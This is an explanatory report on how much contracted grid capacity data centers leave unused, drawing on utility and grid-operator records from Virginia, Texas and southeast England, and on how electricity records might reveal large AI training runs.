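# Unused power capacity in existing data centers and how much AI training it could supply

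## What is the difference between the power a data center has contracted, built and drawn?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers along with their electrical supply, cooling and network links. U.S. data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues expect annual use to reach 649 terawatt-hours by 2030, mostly because of AI servers (*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026).

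People usually give a data center's size in megawatts (MW), but the number can mean different things. A "100 MW data center" may have a utility contract for 100 MW, transformers and cooling that can support 100 MW, or servers that draw 100 MW on a busy day. These figures can differ by a factor of two at the same site. The difference is power that the operator already has available but doesn't use. It matters to grid planners, who want to avoid building lines for demand that never comes, and to researchers who hope to use electricity records to find large AI training runs.

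### From the substation to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center at medium voltage, 13.8 kilovolts in the typical layout given in *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power swings of AI training. A transformer in the site's substation lowers this, usually to 480 volts in the United States and 400 volts in Europe and Asia, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) by Lee, Wojda and colleagues. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery between two converters. If the grid fails, the battery carries the load for the few seconds that backup generators need to start (*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, 2026). Distribution units send the power along the rows of racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside each rack, power supply units turn alternating current into direct current, traditionally at 48 volts, and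 small converters beside each chip reduce it to about one volt.

Every device on this path has a rating that limits the power available downstream of it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives these limits for a working Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need.

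| Stage | Limit at Meta's site |
|---|---|
| Whole site | About 150 MW, in five buildings of about 30 MW each |
| Main switchboard | About 3 MW, planned as 2.7 MW for computing and 0.3 MW for cooling |
| Row-level power panel | 197.5 kW |
| Rack of 36 accelerators | 49.2 kW planned, 72.1 kW with every part at its maximum |
| Single accelerator | 960 W planned, 1,200 W rated |

Several of these limits can be raised or briefly exceeded. Meta used to plan on 2.5 MW of computing for each of a building's twelve main switchboards, or 30 MW per building. The newer planning figure is 2.7 MW per switchboard, or 32.4 MW per building. Cooling used more than its planned share of power for short periods in the summer. Whether a circuit breaker trips depends on how long an overload lasts as well as its size. A row-level panel may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, but it trips within a minute at 40%.

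The choice of power figure matters most at the rack. A 197.5 kW panel could carry two racks at 72.1 kW each or four at 49.2 kW. Meta plans on 49.2 kW, partly because a rack's components seldom all peak at once and partly because Meta's accelerators lose little speed when run somewhat below maximum power. After measuring the racks in use, the company's engineers raised the power limit per accelerator from 960 W to 1,020 W. Meta also lets the combined ratings of its panels and racks exceed the rating of the switchboard that supplies them. This is a form of power oversubscription, which means installing equipment whose combined possible peak exceeds the available power.

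A data center can reach a power limit near the rack while its substation still has plenty of spare capacity. Racks of ordinary servers peak at around 30 kW, whereas AI racks now draw more than 100 kW, so an older building with spare megawatts at the meter may have no row that can supply one. At 48 volts, 100 kW requires a current of over 2,000 amperes inside a single rack, and a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000. Large operators are moving to 800-volt direct current to reduce these currents.

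### Contract, equipment and meter

**Contract capacity** is the maximum power, in megawatts or megavolt-amperes, that a customer's agreement with its utility allows it to draw. (Megavolt-amperes also count the part of the load on the wires that does no useful work, but for most data centers the two figures are close.) The number usually starts as a request. Smith and colleagues define "grid interconnection capacity" as the maximum power that a data center requests at its point of connection, typically through a formal application, and note that it covers computing, cooling and a design margin. Contract capacity can change later. For example, Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, lets very large customers on its GS-5 tariff cut their contracted capacity by up to 20% at no cost if they give 36 months' notice, as Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues report in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026).

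**Built capacity** is the power that the facility's own transformers, backup supplies and cooling can support. The industry often calls this nameplate capacity and counts only the computing load. Built capacity may be well below the contracted power at a site that is still adding halls. Operators keep some of the power and cooling equipment idle as **reserve capacity** so that the site keeps running when another part fails or needs maintenance.

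**Rated power** is the maximum draw that a manufacturer states for an individual chip or server. Manufacturers generally calculate a server's rated power by adding up the thermal design power of each component, which is the heat that the cooling must be able to remove under any workload. Because the components rarely all reach that level at the same time, the sum usually exceeds what the server draws in use.

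**Recorded peak** is the highest demand a site's meter has registered over some period, with demand commonly averaged over 15- or 30-minute intervals. Utilities track it closely because large customers pay a demand charge based on it. **Average draw** is the energy used over a period divided by the hours in it, 8,760 for a year. **Unused contract capacity** is contract capacity minus the recorded peak, so a site that has reached its contract limit even once in that period has none, however little it draws the rest of the time.

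A data center's metered power includes cooling and electrical losses as well as computing. The usual measure of this overhead is **power usage effectiveness** (PUE), which is total facility power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate a national average PUE of 1.45 for 2024, but only 1.145 for facilities that serve AI. A facility drawing 100 MW would therefore have 69 MW for its computers at the average PUE and 87 MW at the AI PUE. Operators publish PUE more readily than almost any other energy figure, but it doesn't measure how much of a site's capacity is in use. A site that draws 12 MW, of which 10 MW reaches the computers, has a PUE of 1.2 whether its contract is for 15 MW or 100 MW.

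### Two percentages for one site

A site might have a 100 MW contract and equipment that can carry 80 MW, counted at the meter. Its meter has never recorded more than 50 MW, and it draws an average of 45 MW over the year.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 45 MW average ÷ 50 MW recorded peak | 90% |
| Capacity utilization rate, against contract | 45 MW average ÷ 100 MW contract | 45% |
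| Capacity utilization rate, against built capacity | 45 MW average ÷ 80 MW built | 56% |
| Unused contract capacity | 100 MW − 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Energy over a year | 45 MW × 8,760 hours | 394 gigawatt-hours |

Load factor measures how steady the demand is, by comparing the site with its own highest moment. The capacity utilization rate compares it with a limit outside that record, which is why the limit has to be named each time. One formula connects them:

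capacity utilization rate = load factor × (recorded peak ÷ capacity)

For the example site, 90% × 50% gives 45%. The energy researcher Tyler Norris drew attention to the confusion in a 2025 article, *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates*. His example is a site that peaks at 80% of its capacity and has a load factor of 90%, so its capacity utilization rate is 72%.

Norris collected cases in which people treated, or seemed to treat, a high load factor as high use of capacity. Duke Energy told North Carolina regulators in 2024 that data centers run at a consistent load factor around the clock, and the consultants Energy Futures Group gave the load factor of a large data center as 90% to 100%. Such statements may be correct, but it is a mistake to multiply the load factor by the contracted power. For the example site, this gives 788 gigawatt-hours a year, exactly twice what the site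 uses.

So the same data center can be correctly described as running at 90% or at half capacity, depending on the measure. Bertolacini and colleagues at the consultancy E3, in a study funded by the data center company CloudHQ, put the typical load factor at 80% to 90%, compared with 30% to 40% for homes. Smith and colleagues put average use of interconnection capacity at around 50%, but warn that this is "not well documented".

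The choice of ratio makes a large difference at national scale. The 649 terawatt-hours that Smith and colleagues expect in 2030 equal an average draw of 74 gigawatts (GW), which they divide by 50% to get 148 GW of interconnection capacity. An earlier white paper, E3's *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024), assumes a load factor of 86%, which would turn the same energy into 86 GW. If both ratios held, the sites' own peaks would add up to roughly 86 GW, and the other 62 GW would be contracted capacity that no site ever uses. Neither ratio was measured across the whole fleet, so the 62 GW is an illustration rather than an estimate of the gap.

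The choice of denominator can decide whether a data center passes a legal test. A draft French tax rule sets a minimum of 55% for "IT power utilization", the average power of the computing equipment divided by its maximum. That maximum could mean the equipment's nameplate power, the output of the manufacturer's power calculator, or the capacity that the data center allocates to the equipment. *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* (Rahkonen, 2026) concludes that few data centers, if any, would pass if the maximum were nameplate power, while some might pass if it were the calculator's output.

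Engineers also use "utilization" to mean how hard a server is computing, a measure that involves no electrical limit. Smith and colleagues estimate that an AI server draws about 20% of its rated power even when it is computing nothing.

### Training runs and the electricity record

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. A training run is one such computation from start to finish, and for the largest models it uses thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

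Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total stays the same whichever chips the developer uses and however many. A count of chips would be a poor measure because a new chip does the work of several old ones, and a count of days would depend on the number of chips. The largest runs had reached about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2024. Proposed agreements on AI often set thresholds in total FLOP for a run or in FLOP per second for a facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) discusses both forms.

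Every operation uses energy, so an observer can estimate the number of training operations from a data center's electricity use. The observer divides the energy at the meter by PUE to remove cooling and losses, multiplies the result by the estimated share that goes to accelerators doing training, and then multiplies by the number of operations those accelerators perform per joule. Meta found that its GB200 accelerators deliver twice the performance per watt of the earlier H100, so mistaking one for the other in the last step would make the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

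Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, proposed energy monitoring as one of ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs or data centers. They say a country could use it without the consent of the country it suspects, by obtaining grid data through espionage or placing devices that measure grid activity. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected the growth was exaggerated. They acknowledge that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that estimating FLOP from energy use needs more research.

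The idea has since spread, and five of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include power consumption monitoring. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a more detailed signal than total energy, the repeating rhythm of training in a facility's power draw.

Grid connection paperwork provides a simpler record, at least for new sites. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer who wants to connect a data center notifies the grid operator, which clarifies the plan, places it in a queue and eventually reaches an agreement. This process leaves a dated record that includes a number of megawatts.

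Growth under an existing agreement leaves no such record because it doesn't change the site's allocated capacity. Grid operators generally calculate the room left on a line or substation as its thermal limit minus the capacity they have already allocated, according to Song and colleagues. The example site therefore counts for 100 MW whether it draws 50 MW or 100 MW. Filling the building with accelerators would raise the meter readings and the bill, but the allocation would still be 100 MW.

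Operators have an ordinary commercial reason to add load under an existing contract. A data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while work on the grid side takes 5 to 10 years, and grid operators in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had stopped accepting new connection applications by the time Song and colleagues wrote. Rising load under an old contract is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hiding something. A monitor who relies on connection records still needs to know how much load a site can add before its operator has to make a new request. At the example site, the existing equipment would allow another 30 MW, and the contract would allow another 50 MW if the operator installed more transformers and cooling.

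## How much of their contracted grid capacity do data centers use?

The example site in the previous section used half of its contracted capacity at its peak, and published meter readings suggest that this is realistic. In Virginia and Texas, the recorded peaks of data centers and other very large customers add up to between 40% and 65% of the capacity that utilities and grid operators have granted them. Average draw is lower, and at a sample of mostly small sites in southeast England it is about 20%. These readings come from a few companies that each compare a different measure of demand with a different limit, and none publishes a separate figure for AI campuses.

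### Peak demand against signed agreements

Dominion Energy serves the largest data center market in the world. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), by the director of Dominion's data center practice, compares its data center customers' billing demand with the capacity in their signed service agreements. In 2024 the agreements covered 8,115 MW and billing demand was 3,584 MW, or 44%, a gap of about 4,500 MW. For 2025 the agreements covered 8,885 MW and Blackwell forecast a billing demand of 4,149 MW, or 47%, a gap of about 4,700 MW.

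Utilities calculate demand charges from billing demand, which is normally a customer's highest metered demand in a month. Dominion's ratio is therefore close to the one needed here, recorded peak divided by contract capacity. It could be slightly too high, because some tariffs set a minimum billing demand that a half-empty site must pay for even when its metered demand is lower. Contract capacity under agreements signed by July 2025 also rises in steps to 9,815 MW by 2028, and the 2025 demand would be 42% of that total.

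Blackwell puts the industry's load factor at about 90%. If that holds for Dominion's customers, they drew about 3,200 MW on average in 2024, or 40% of their contracted capacity.

The combined 44% is a poor guide to how much of its contracted capacity any single site uses. Dominion had 54 data center customers, and seven of them accounted for 72% of demand. Every customer could be using 44% of its contract, or some could be close to their limits while others have nearly empty buildings.

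The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, reports approved capacity and actual demand for "large loads", customers of at least 75 MW. These include data centers and cryptocurrency miners. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 9,042 MW with approval to energize, meaning permission to start drawing power. In March 2026 these customers' individual peaks added up to 3,883 MW, 43% of the approved amount. (The slides print the year as 2025, apparently by mistake.) Their highest combined demand at any one moment was 3,801 MW, almost the same, so their peaks came close together or their demand barely changed during the month.

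The share of contracted capacity that data centers use depends heavily on the period measured. ERCOT also records the highest demand that each large load has ever reached, and its April bulletin (ERCOT, 2026) put the total of these all-time peaks at 5.9 GW. It listed another 3.2 GW as approved but not operating. The two figures add up to the total approved, so the 3.2 GW appears to include spare capacity at running sites as well as projects that haven't started. Measured by all-time peaks, the Texas customers have used 65% of their approved capacity, compared with 43% in a single month. The all-time figure is the better guide to unused contract capacity, because a site that has reached a level once has shown that it can do so again.

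ERCOT already plans for the possibility that customers will use the rest of their contracted capacity. In its June bulletin, ERCOT (2026) described four groups of large loads that could together disconnect more than 3,200 MW during a grid fault. None of the groups currently operates above the level ERCOT considers risky, but they could if all approved loads rose to full capacity.

### Requests and early-stage agreements

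Headline figures for data center demand are often several times larger than these totals because they include projects that can't yet draw power. Dominion's most quoted figure is 47 GW under contract as of July 2025. In a letter to PJM, the regional grid operator, Blackwell (2026) split the total among the three agreements that a customer signs in turn.

| Agreement | Capacity | What it involves |
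|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter of authorization | 30.1 GW | The customer has control of a site and pays a $250,000 deposit. Dominion spends 9 to 12 months working out what the site would need, what it would cost and when it could have power. The customer has no obligation to continue. |
| Construction letter of authorization | 7.1 GW | Dominion reserves capacity and starts building. The customer must reimburse Dominion if it cancels, and it pays deposits for equipment with long delivery times. |
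| Electric service agreement | 9.8 GW | The customer signs this when the infrastructure is complete. It sets the contract capacity, and Dominion won't install a meter without it. |

Engineering letters make up 64% of the 47 GW, and Dominion doesn't treat them as firm load. The construction letters are firm, but the lines and substations needed to supply that load haven't been built yet. Only the 9.8 GW of service agreements can include unused capacity at existing data centers, and some of that 9.8 GW doesn't become available until 2028.

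Blackwell also checks Dominion's demand forecast against the contracts, and notes that the service agreements and construction letters would cover forecast demand through 2045. This is true only if customers eventually use nearly all of the 16.9 GW. If they kept using about 45% of it, they would use 7.6 GW, which Dominion forecasts demand will reach in 2031.

The best-known Texas figure measures data centers' power use against the amount they requested. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, by ERCOT executives Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), reported that data centers with in-service dates from 2022 to 2024 drew 49.8% of their requested power. New large loads of all kinds started about 220 days late on average. ERCOT needed these figures because Texas utilities had raised their forecast of data center growth by 2030 from 30 GW to 78 GW in a single year.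 Much of the increase came from projects that had no signed agreement, only a letter from a utility officer vouching for the load.

For its 2025 transmission plan, ERCOT counted loads with signed contracts at 100% and reduced the others. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) gives the example of a 100 MW data center supported only by an officer's letter. ERCOT multiplied the 100 MW by 55.4%, the share of such load that had come into service by February 2025, and then by 49.8%, leaving 27.6 MW. Counting contracted loads in full was a planning rule and doesn't show that those customers draw their full amount.

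The 49.8% may understate how much of their contracts these data centers used, because a developer can contract for less power than it requests. A developer that requests 200 MW, signs for 150 MW and draws 100 MW has used 50% of its request but 67% of its contract. The data centers were also no more than about three years old when ERCOT measured them, so some were probably still adding servers.

ERCOT has since changed its method. Its 2026 forecast, compiled from utilities' submissions, reached 368 GW for 2032, although the highest demand on the Texas grid in May 2026 was 78 GW. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's utility regulator two ways to correct the forecast. One was to apply a new realization rate, based on how many of the computing projects due by March 2026 had started. The other was to count the projects that qualified for "Batch Zero",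 a joint study that sorts requests of 75 MW or more by how far they have advanced. The regulator chose Batch Zero on June 18.

The new forecast will therefore depend on which projects are mature enough to count, and no official figure has replaced the 49.8%. In July, ERCOT (2026) was still using the large loads from its 2025 forecast as a placeholder in data for the national reliability assessment. In August, ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) warned the regulator that a delay in classifying the projects would also delay the new forecast.

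### Average draw in southeast England

The most detailed public data come from UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the southeast and east of England. For each data center, it reports the power drawn in each half-hour since January 2023 as a percentage of the maximum import capacity the customer has booked. It identified more than 100 operational sites from its own records and outside sources, and removed those that stayed at 0% throughout the year. To hide the sites' identities, it publishes only these percentages, each connection's voltage, and whether it believes the site is an enterprise data center, which a company runs for itself, or a colocation data center, which rents space and power to others.

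The trade publication Computer Weekly analyzed almost 5.4 million of these readings, covering 96 sites up to April 2026. Its *Data dive* puts average use at just over 20% of booked capacity. It reports averages of 12% for the 12 sites with extra-high-voltage connections, which are generally the largest, and 18% for the 24 low-voltage sites. The article gives no average for the other 60 sites, which have high-voltage connections, but an average of about 22% to 23% for them would match the overall figure.

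The 12% for the largest sites needs the most caution. It comes from only 12 connections, and their percentage fell sharply in autumn 2023, probably because operators brought new capacity into service. Booking more capacity lowers a customer's percentage even if its power draw stays the same. The published data don't include the booked amounts, so outside analysts can't be certain how much of the drop came from added capacity and how much from lower power use.

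Unused contract capacity depends on each site's highest reading, so an average of 20% doesn't mean that 80% of the capacity is unused. UK Power Networks also used to publish each site's maximum, defined as its highest half-hourly demand divided by its booked capacity, but has archived that dataset. Anyone with the half-hourly readings can recalculate the maximum.

*The Cloud Kettle Index*, Prismatic Labs' independent analysis of the same 96 sites, found that weekday load varies by at most 5.8% across the day, so a typical day's peak is only slightly above its average. However, a combined profile hides the effects of heatwaves, tests and gradual growth, and some sites may have reached a much higher peak at least once in three years.

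The method could also make use look lower than it is. UK Power Networks adds up the booked capacity of all the meters at a site, and many data centers have two supply lines in case one fails. Suppose a site has two 10 megavolt-ampere lines and draws 4 megavolt-amperes. It uses 20% of its booked capacity if the customer has booked both lines in full, and 40% if the agreement counts the capacity only once. The public data don't identify sites with duplicate bookings.

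The average also gives a small server room the same weight as a large campus, because the public data don't include megawatt figures. Computer Weekly separately counted 80 data centers in the region with a combined capacity of 798 MW, or about 10 MW each. Dominion's ratio is based on total megawatts, so its largest customers dominate it. In slides for UK Power Networks, Kelly describes the data centers now seeking connections as dwarfing those already on the network. The English readings are therefore a poor guide to what developers are building now, although they are a good record of the sites that existed before the AI boom.

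The sample changes because UK Power Networks reviews it every quarter. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026), a study of Europe's energy transition, used readings for 87 sites up to July 2025. Nine months later, Computer Weekly had readings for 96.

### Do sites grow into their contracts?

A new site normally uses a small share of its contracted capacity at first because its operator installs servers over several years. According to Blackwell, cloud companies usually take three to five years to reach their planned load, colocation companies take five to seven, and cryptocurrency miners take about one. In a fast-growing market, this delay alone could produce a large gap between contracted and used capacity. Dominion's data center demand nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, from 1,808 MW to 3,584 MW. If every customer had contracted in 2020 for the load it would need in 2024, customers would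 have used only about half of their contracted capacity in 2020, even though every site later used all of it.

The best test of this explanation is *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a paper by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues that the consultancy DNV and ERCOT prepared together. ERCOT supplied readings for 54 sites in Texas, from the start of their electric service to August 2025. The sites were 28 cloud data centers run by hyperscalers (the companies that operate computing on the largest scale), 6 hyperscale AI sites, 7 colocation sites and 13 cryptocurrency mines. The paper divides each site's daily peak by its authorized grid connection, then follows the sites that had been computing for at least four and a half years.

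At these older sites, the highest peak demand to date rose during the first year or two, then leveled off at an average of 40% to 50% of the authorized connection. Because it stopped rising well short of 100%, a large part of the gap between peak demand and authorized capacity appears to be lasting, rather than a result of new sites still filling up.

Use on an ordinary day was even lower. The average daily peak stayed around 20% of the authorized connection for the first 1,000 days, then rose gradually to 30% after five and a half years. This suggests that sites keep adding load, even though they seldom set new records. However, the average includes fewer sites toward the end of the period, and part of the rise may be because those that remain are busier.

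These figures also leave out the time before a site starts computing. Rosenberg and colleagues began counting when a site's load first became substantial, which they judged by eye from the readings. Half of the 28 cloud sites reached that point within 88 days of first drawing power, but a tenth took 1,042 days or longer. Until then, the operators used almost none of their grid capacity.

The English readings also suggest that the gap between contracted and used capacity is lasting. The dataset contains almost 5.4 million half-hourly readings, compared with about 5.6 million in a complete record for 96 sites from January 2023 to April 2026. Most of the sites must therefore have had working meters for the whole period, yet average use across the sites was only about 20% of contracted capacity.

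Dominion's 90% load factor does not mean that data centers run near their highest-ever peaks. Dominion applies it to billing demand, which usually reflects a recent month, and a data center can run steadily from hour to hour while staying far below its record, for example after a customer moves out or a test ends. In Texas, an ordinary day's peak of 20% to 30% is only about half of a site's highest-ever peak. *Powering the Future of AI* gives a load factor above 52% for a set of Texas hyperscale sites and describes more daily and seasonal variation there than in the English readings.

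### Leased power in colocation buildings

In colocation data centers, tenants also contract with the landlord for capacity. *'Absolutely Ridiculous'*, an article in the commercial property publication Bisnow, reports that tenants typically use less than 60% of the capacity they lease. This figure comes from several industry executives, not from metering. Chris Downie, head of the colocation company Flexential, put the figure for smaller customers at "probably 60%". Tim Bright of T5 Data Centers said his company knows tenants will use at most 80% of their allocation.

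Bisnow also quotes a Cato Digital estimate that data centers in Northern Virginia had never used more than about 1,200 MW of the roughly 2,000 MW allocated to them. Dominion's meter readings don't support this as a total for the market, since its data center customers had a billing demand of 1,421 MW as early as 2019 and 2,767 MW in 2022. Cato may have counted only colocation buildings, or only the power that reaches the servers. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells data center capacity by promising the same power to more than one tenant.

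Even if tenants do use 60% of the power they lease, a building may use a different share of its grid contract. A lease covers the power delivered to the tenant's equipment, whereas the grid contract also covers cooling and any unleased space. If a landlord has leased three-quarters of a building's capacity and the tenants use 60% of that, they use 45% of the building's capacity.

### How far the figures can be compared

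| Source and period | Sample | Demand measured | Limit | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, 2024 | 54 data center customers in Virginia | Billing demand | Signed service agreements | 44% |
| ERCOT, March 2026 | Large loads in Texas, including crypto | Each load's peak that month | Approval to energize | 43% |
| ERCOT, April 2026 | Same group | Each load's highest peak ever | Approval to energize | About 65% |
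| Rosenberg and colleagues, to August 2025 | Texas sites with at least 4.5 years of computing | Highest peak to date | Authorized connection | 40–50% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, to August 2025 | Same group | Average daily peak | Authorized connection | 20–30% |
| Computer Weekly, 2023 to April 2026 | 96 mostly small sites in England | Average of all half-hours | Booked import capacity | Just over 20% |
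| Vegas and colleagues, in-service dates 2022–2024 | New data centers in Texas | Load in service | Requested capacity | 49.8% |
| Bisnow, expert estimates | Colocation tenants | Power used | Leased capacity | Under 60% |

Only the four rows that compare a recorded peak with granted capacity bear directly on unused contract capacity. Their peaks range from 40% to about 65% of granted capacity, which leaves 35% to 60% unused. The 65% figure counts every load at the highest level it has ever reached, so it gives the most cautious estimate of how much a site could add. It is also the figure most affected by cryptocurrency mines, which fill their connections much faster than data centers do.

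The similar percentages near the middle of the table support one another less than they appear to. Vegas and colleagues' 49.8% is a share of requested capacity, while Dominion's 44% is a share of the capacity in signed agreements for sites already on the grid. The three Texas figures based on granted capacity aren't fully independent, because they all come from ERCOT's records and some sites probably appear in more than one.

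Metered data centers draw an average of about 40% of their contracted capacity in Virginia and less than 30% at the older Texas sites, below the 50% that Smith and colleagues assumed. If the Virginia ratio applied nationally, the 74 GW average draw they expect in 2030 would require 185 GW of interconnection capacity rather than the 148 GW they calculated.

### The missing figures for AI campuses

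The data are weakest for the sites most likely to host large training runs. Rosenberg and colleagues had data for six hyperscale AI sites but published only one set of capacity figures, which combines all types of site. Those figures cover only sites that had begun computing by about early 2021, well before most companies began building large AI campuses. The English dataset has no AI category, and Dominion doesn't divide its customers by the kind of computing they do.

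In the Texas paper, at least half of the six AI sites began substantial computing as soon as they had power, but a quarter waited about 686 days or longer. Six sites are too few to show how common such delays are, but they show that an AI operator can hold an almost idle connection for nearly two years.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that campuses of more than 100 MW will use between 50% and 80% of their power capacity. It bases the range on cooling overhead, the share of floor space with running equipment and how hard the equipment works. The top of that range would leave much less capacity unused than the Texas and Virginia readings show. A high figure is plausible because AI operators have good reason to run their expensive chips close to full load, but the range is a judgment about sites that mostly don't exist yet.

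Utilities could calculate how much of its contracted capacity a campus uses from two numbers they already have, its contract capacity and its highest meter reading. Customer confidentiality limits what they can publish. In some of its charts, ERCOT merges any category with fewer than five customers so that readers can't identify them. Most utilities serve only a few AI campuses, so a similar rule would often keep them from reporting those campuses as a separate category.

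## Why does so much power capacity go unused?

Metered data centers leave roughly 35% to 60% of their contract capacity unused, and the cause determines whether that capacity could support more servers. An empty hall with working transformers and cooling needs only servers. Using a backup transformer to power more servers would leave the site without a backup.

Vadhan, Hebblethwaite and colleagues estimate in the Accenture report *The new playbook to energize AI data center development* that conventional designs leave unused 50% to 60% of the utility capacity that sites secure. They attribute this to headroom for rare peaks, redundancy and rigid boundaries between systems, but don't estimate how much each contributes. The figure comes from Verrus, a vendor of the more flexible designs that they recommend.

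### Slow filling

Utilities need years to build lines and substations, so operators ask early for the load they expect to have much later. Data center companies prefer to have infrastructure in place ahead of load, and Blackwell tells regulators and forecasters to expect this. In Texas, developers told Rosenberg and colleagues that planning and permitting take four to six years, and construction another 1.5 to 2.5 years. An operator that contracted only for its first year's load could face a similar wait each time it grew.

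The load then takes several years to build up, and about two years longer in colocation buildings than at cloud companies. Blackwell separates the data center company's ramp-up from the end user's, which helps explain the difference. A cloud company fills its own building, but a colocation landlord has to find tenants, who then install their servers over several more years.

Some utility contracts give data centers years to reach their full load. AEP Ohio's tariff for data centers of 25 MW or more has a 12-year contract, with four years for the load to build up and eight more after that, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025). If a site's load grew steadily from zero to its full contracted capacity over those four years, it would use half of that capacity on average during the buildup.

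Slow filling explains much more of the unused capacity at a new site than at an old one. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) lists the discounts that forecasters apply to connection requests, and it separates the time a project needs to reach its full requested capacity from the ratio of its actual peak to its requested peak. A site can finish filling and still peak at half of its request, and the older Texas sites followed a similar pattern.

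Unused power is easiest to use in a finished but empty hall, because the transformers and cooling are already there and the operator needs only racks, network links and staff. Customers may take several years to fill a hall, while a training run lasts weeks or months, so training servers could use the space until those customers need it. If the operator has contracted for the power but hasn't yet fitted out the hall, it has to buy and install the electrical and cooling equipment first.

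### Buffers added by tenants and buyers

A company that leases space in a data center usually starts by asking its teams how much computing they expect to need. Each team has a reason to guess high, because it will take the blame for an outage but won't pay for the spare capacity. The procurement department then adds its own margin. Bisnow describes leases far larger than the tenant will ever need.

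Colocation companies, which lease out data center space, add to the unused capacity. Blackwell points out that they sell capacity rather than use it themselves, and that several of them may request grid power in the hope of winning the same customer. Having too little power also costs much more than having too much. Vadhan and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay at a 100 MW site defers about $235 million in lease revenue for a colocation company and more than $1 billion in revenue for a company that sells AI models.

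Dean Nelson, the chief executive of Cato Digital, told Bisnow that half of Uber's data centers once failed while he worked there, and its entire worldwide workload moved to the ones on the East Coast. Power use there rose by only about 10%. Nelson takes this as proof that Uber had leased far too much capacity. The example suggests this but doesn't prove it, because Nelson didn't say how much of the leased capacity Uber was already using. Servers also draw power when they have little to do, so power use needn't rise in proportion to workload.

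Companies that run their own buildings can have the same problem for a different reason. In *Right-Sizing Data Center Capital for Cloud Migration* (about 2017), the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey described firms where one department buys the computers while another buys the cooling and pays the electricity bill, so neither has much reason to match the cooling to the computers. Koomey also cited an estimate that 20% to 30% of the servers in a typical enterprise data center use electricity without doing anything useful, so such a company could free some power by switching those servers off.

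A tenant can use its buffer immediately because the circuits already reach its racks. The landlord generally can't use it, because leases guarantee the tenant the full amount at all times and tenants insist on penalties if it isn't available. The landlord also has little incentive to push for different terms, since it gets paid for leased capacity whether or not the tenant draws it.

### Servers budgeted at their rated power

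Before installing a rack, an operator assigns it a share of the power on its circuit. If that share equals the sum of the power ratings of the rack's components, the rack will almost never draw all of it.

Meta planned for 49.2 kW per rack, although a rack's maximum is 72.1 kW. To reach the lower figure, Ardestani and colleagues counted storage drives at 60% of their rating, one set of network cards at 80%, management electronics at 50%, and accelerators at 960 W each. This brought the total to about 56 kW, and they then subtracted roughly another tenth. The site has about 2,300 such racks, which would need 166 MW at their maximum, more than the whole site can supply, but need 113 MW at the planned level.

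Some power goes unused even when companies budget it carefully. Microsoft estimates each rack's peak power use by running benchmark programs at the level of use it expects, and allocates power on that basis. *Flex*, by Zhang, Kumbhare and colleagues, examined 128 Microsoft server rooms in September 2020, after the company had allocated all their power except an emergency reserve. The rooms peaked at 65% to 80% of the allocated power. Slow filling and backup equipment can't explain the unused 20% to 35%, because the rooms were full and the calculation excludes the backup. However, the rooms ran ordinary cloud workloads, and AI servers may run closer to their budgets.

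To use this capacity, an operator has to measure how much power its racks actually draw and install controls that slow servers down if too many peak at once, but it doesn't have to change the wiring.

### Reserve capacity

Engineers describe reserve equipment in terms of N, the equipment needed to carry the full load. An N+1 layout has one spare unit that backs up a whole group, while a 2N layout duplicates everything. A 4N/3 layout, also called "four to make three", spreads the spare capacity across four working units.

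| Layout for a 30 MW load | Installed | Normal operation | After one failure | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | Four 10 MW units | Three units carry 10 MW each and one waits | The spare takes over | 25% |
| 2N | Two 30 MW systems | Each carries 15 MW | The other carries all 30 MW | 50% |
| 4N/3 | Four 10 MW units | Each carries 7.5 MW | The other three rise to 10 MW each | 25% |

The idle share in an N+1 layout depends on the size of the group. One spare for three working units leaves 25% of the equipment idle, while one spare for nine leaves 10%. Zhang and colleagues put the idle share of power and cooling in a typical high-availability data center at 10% to 50%, with a large N+1 group at the low end and full duplication at the high end.

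Operators often mix the layouts. According to *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions through Grid-Forming* (2026), sites built so that staff can service any part without a shutdown generally use N+1 for grid supply and generators, and 2N for the UPS and the distribution behind it. Power passes through each stage in turn, so the stage with the lowest safe limit sets the site's built capacity, and the idle shares don't multiply.

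#### Does the grid contract include the reserve?

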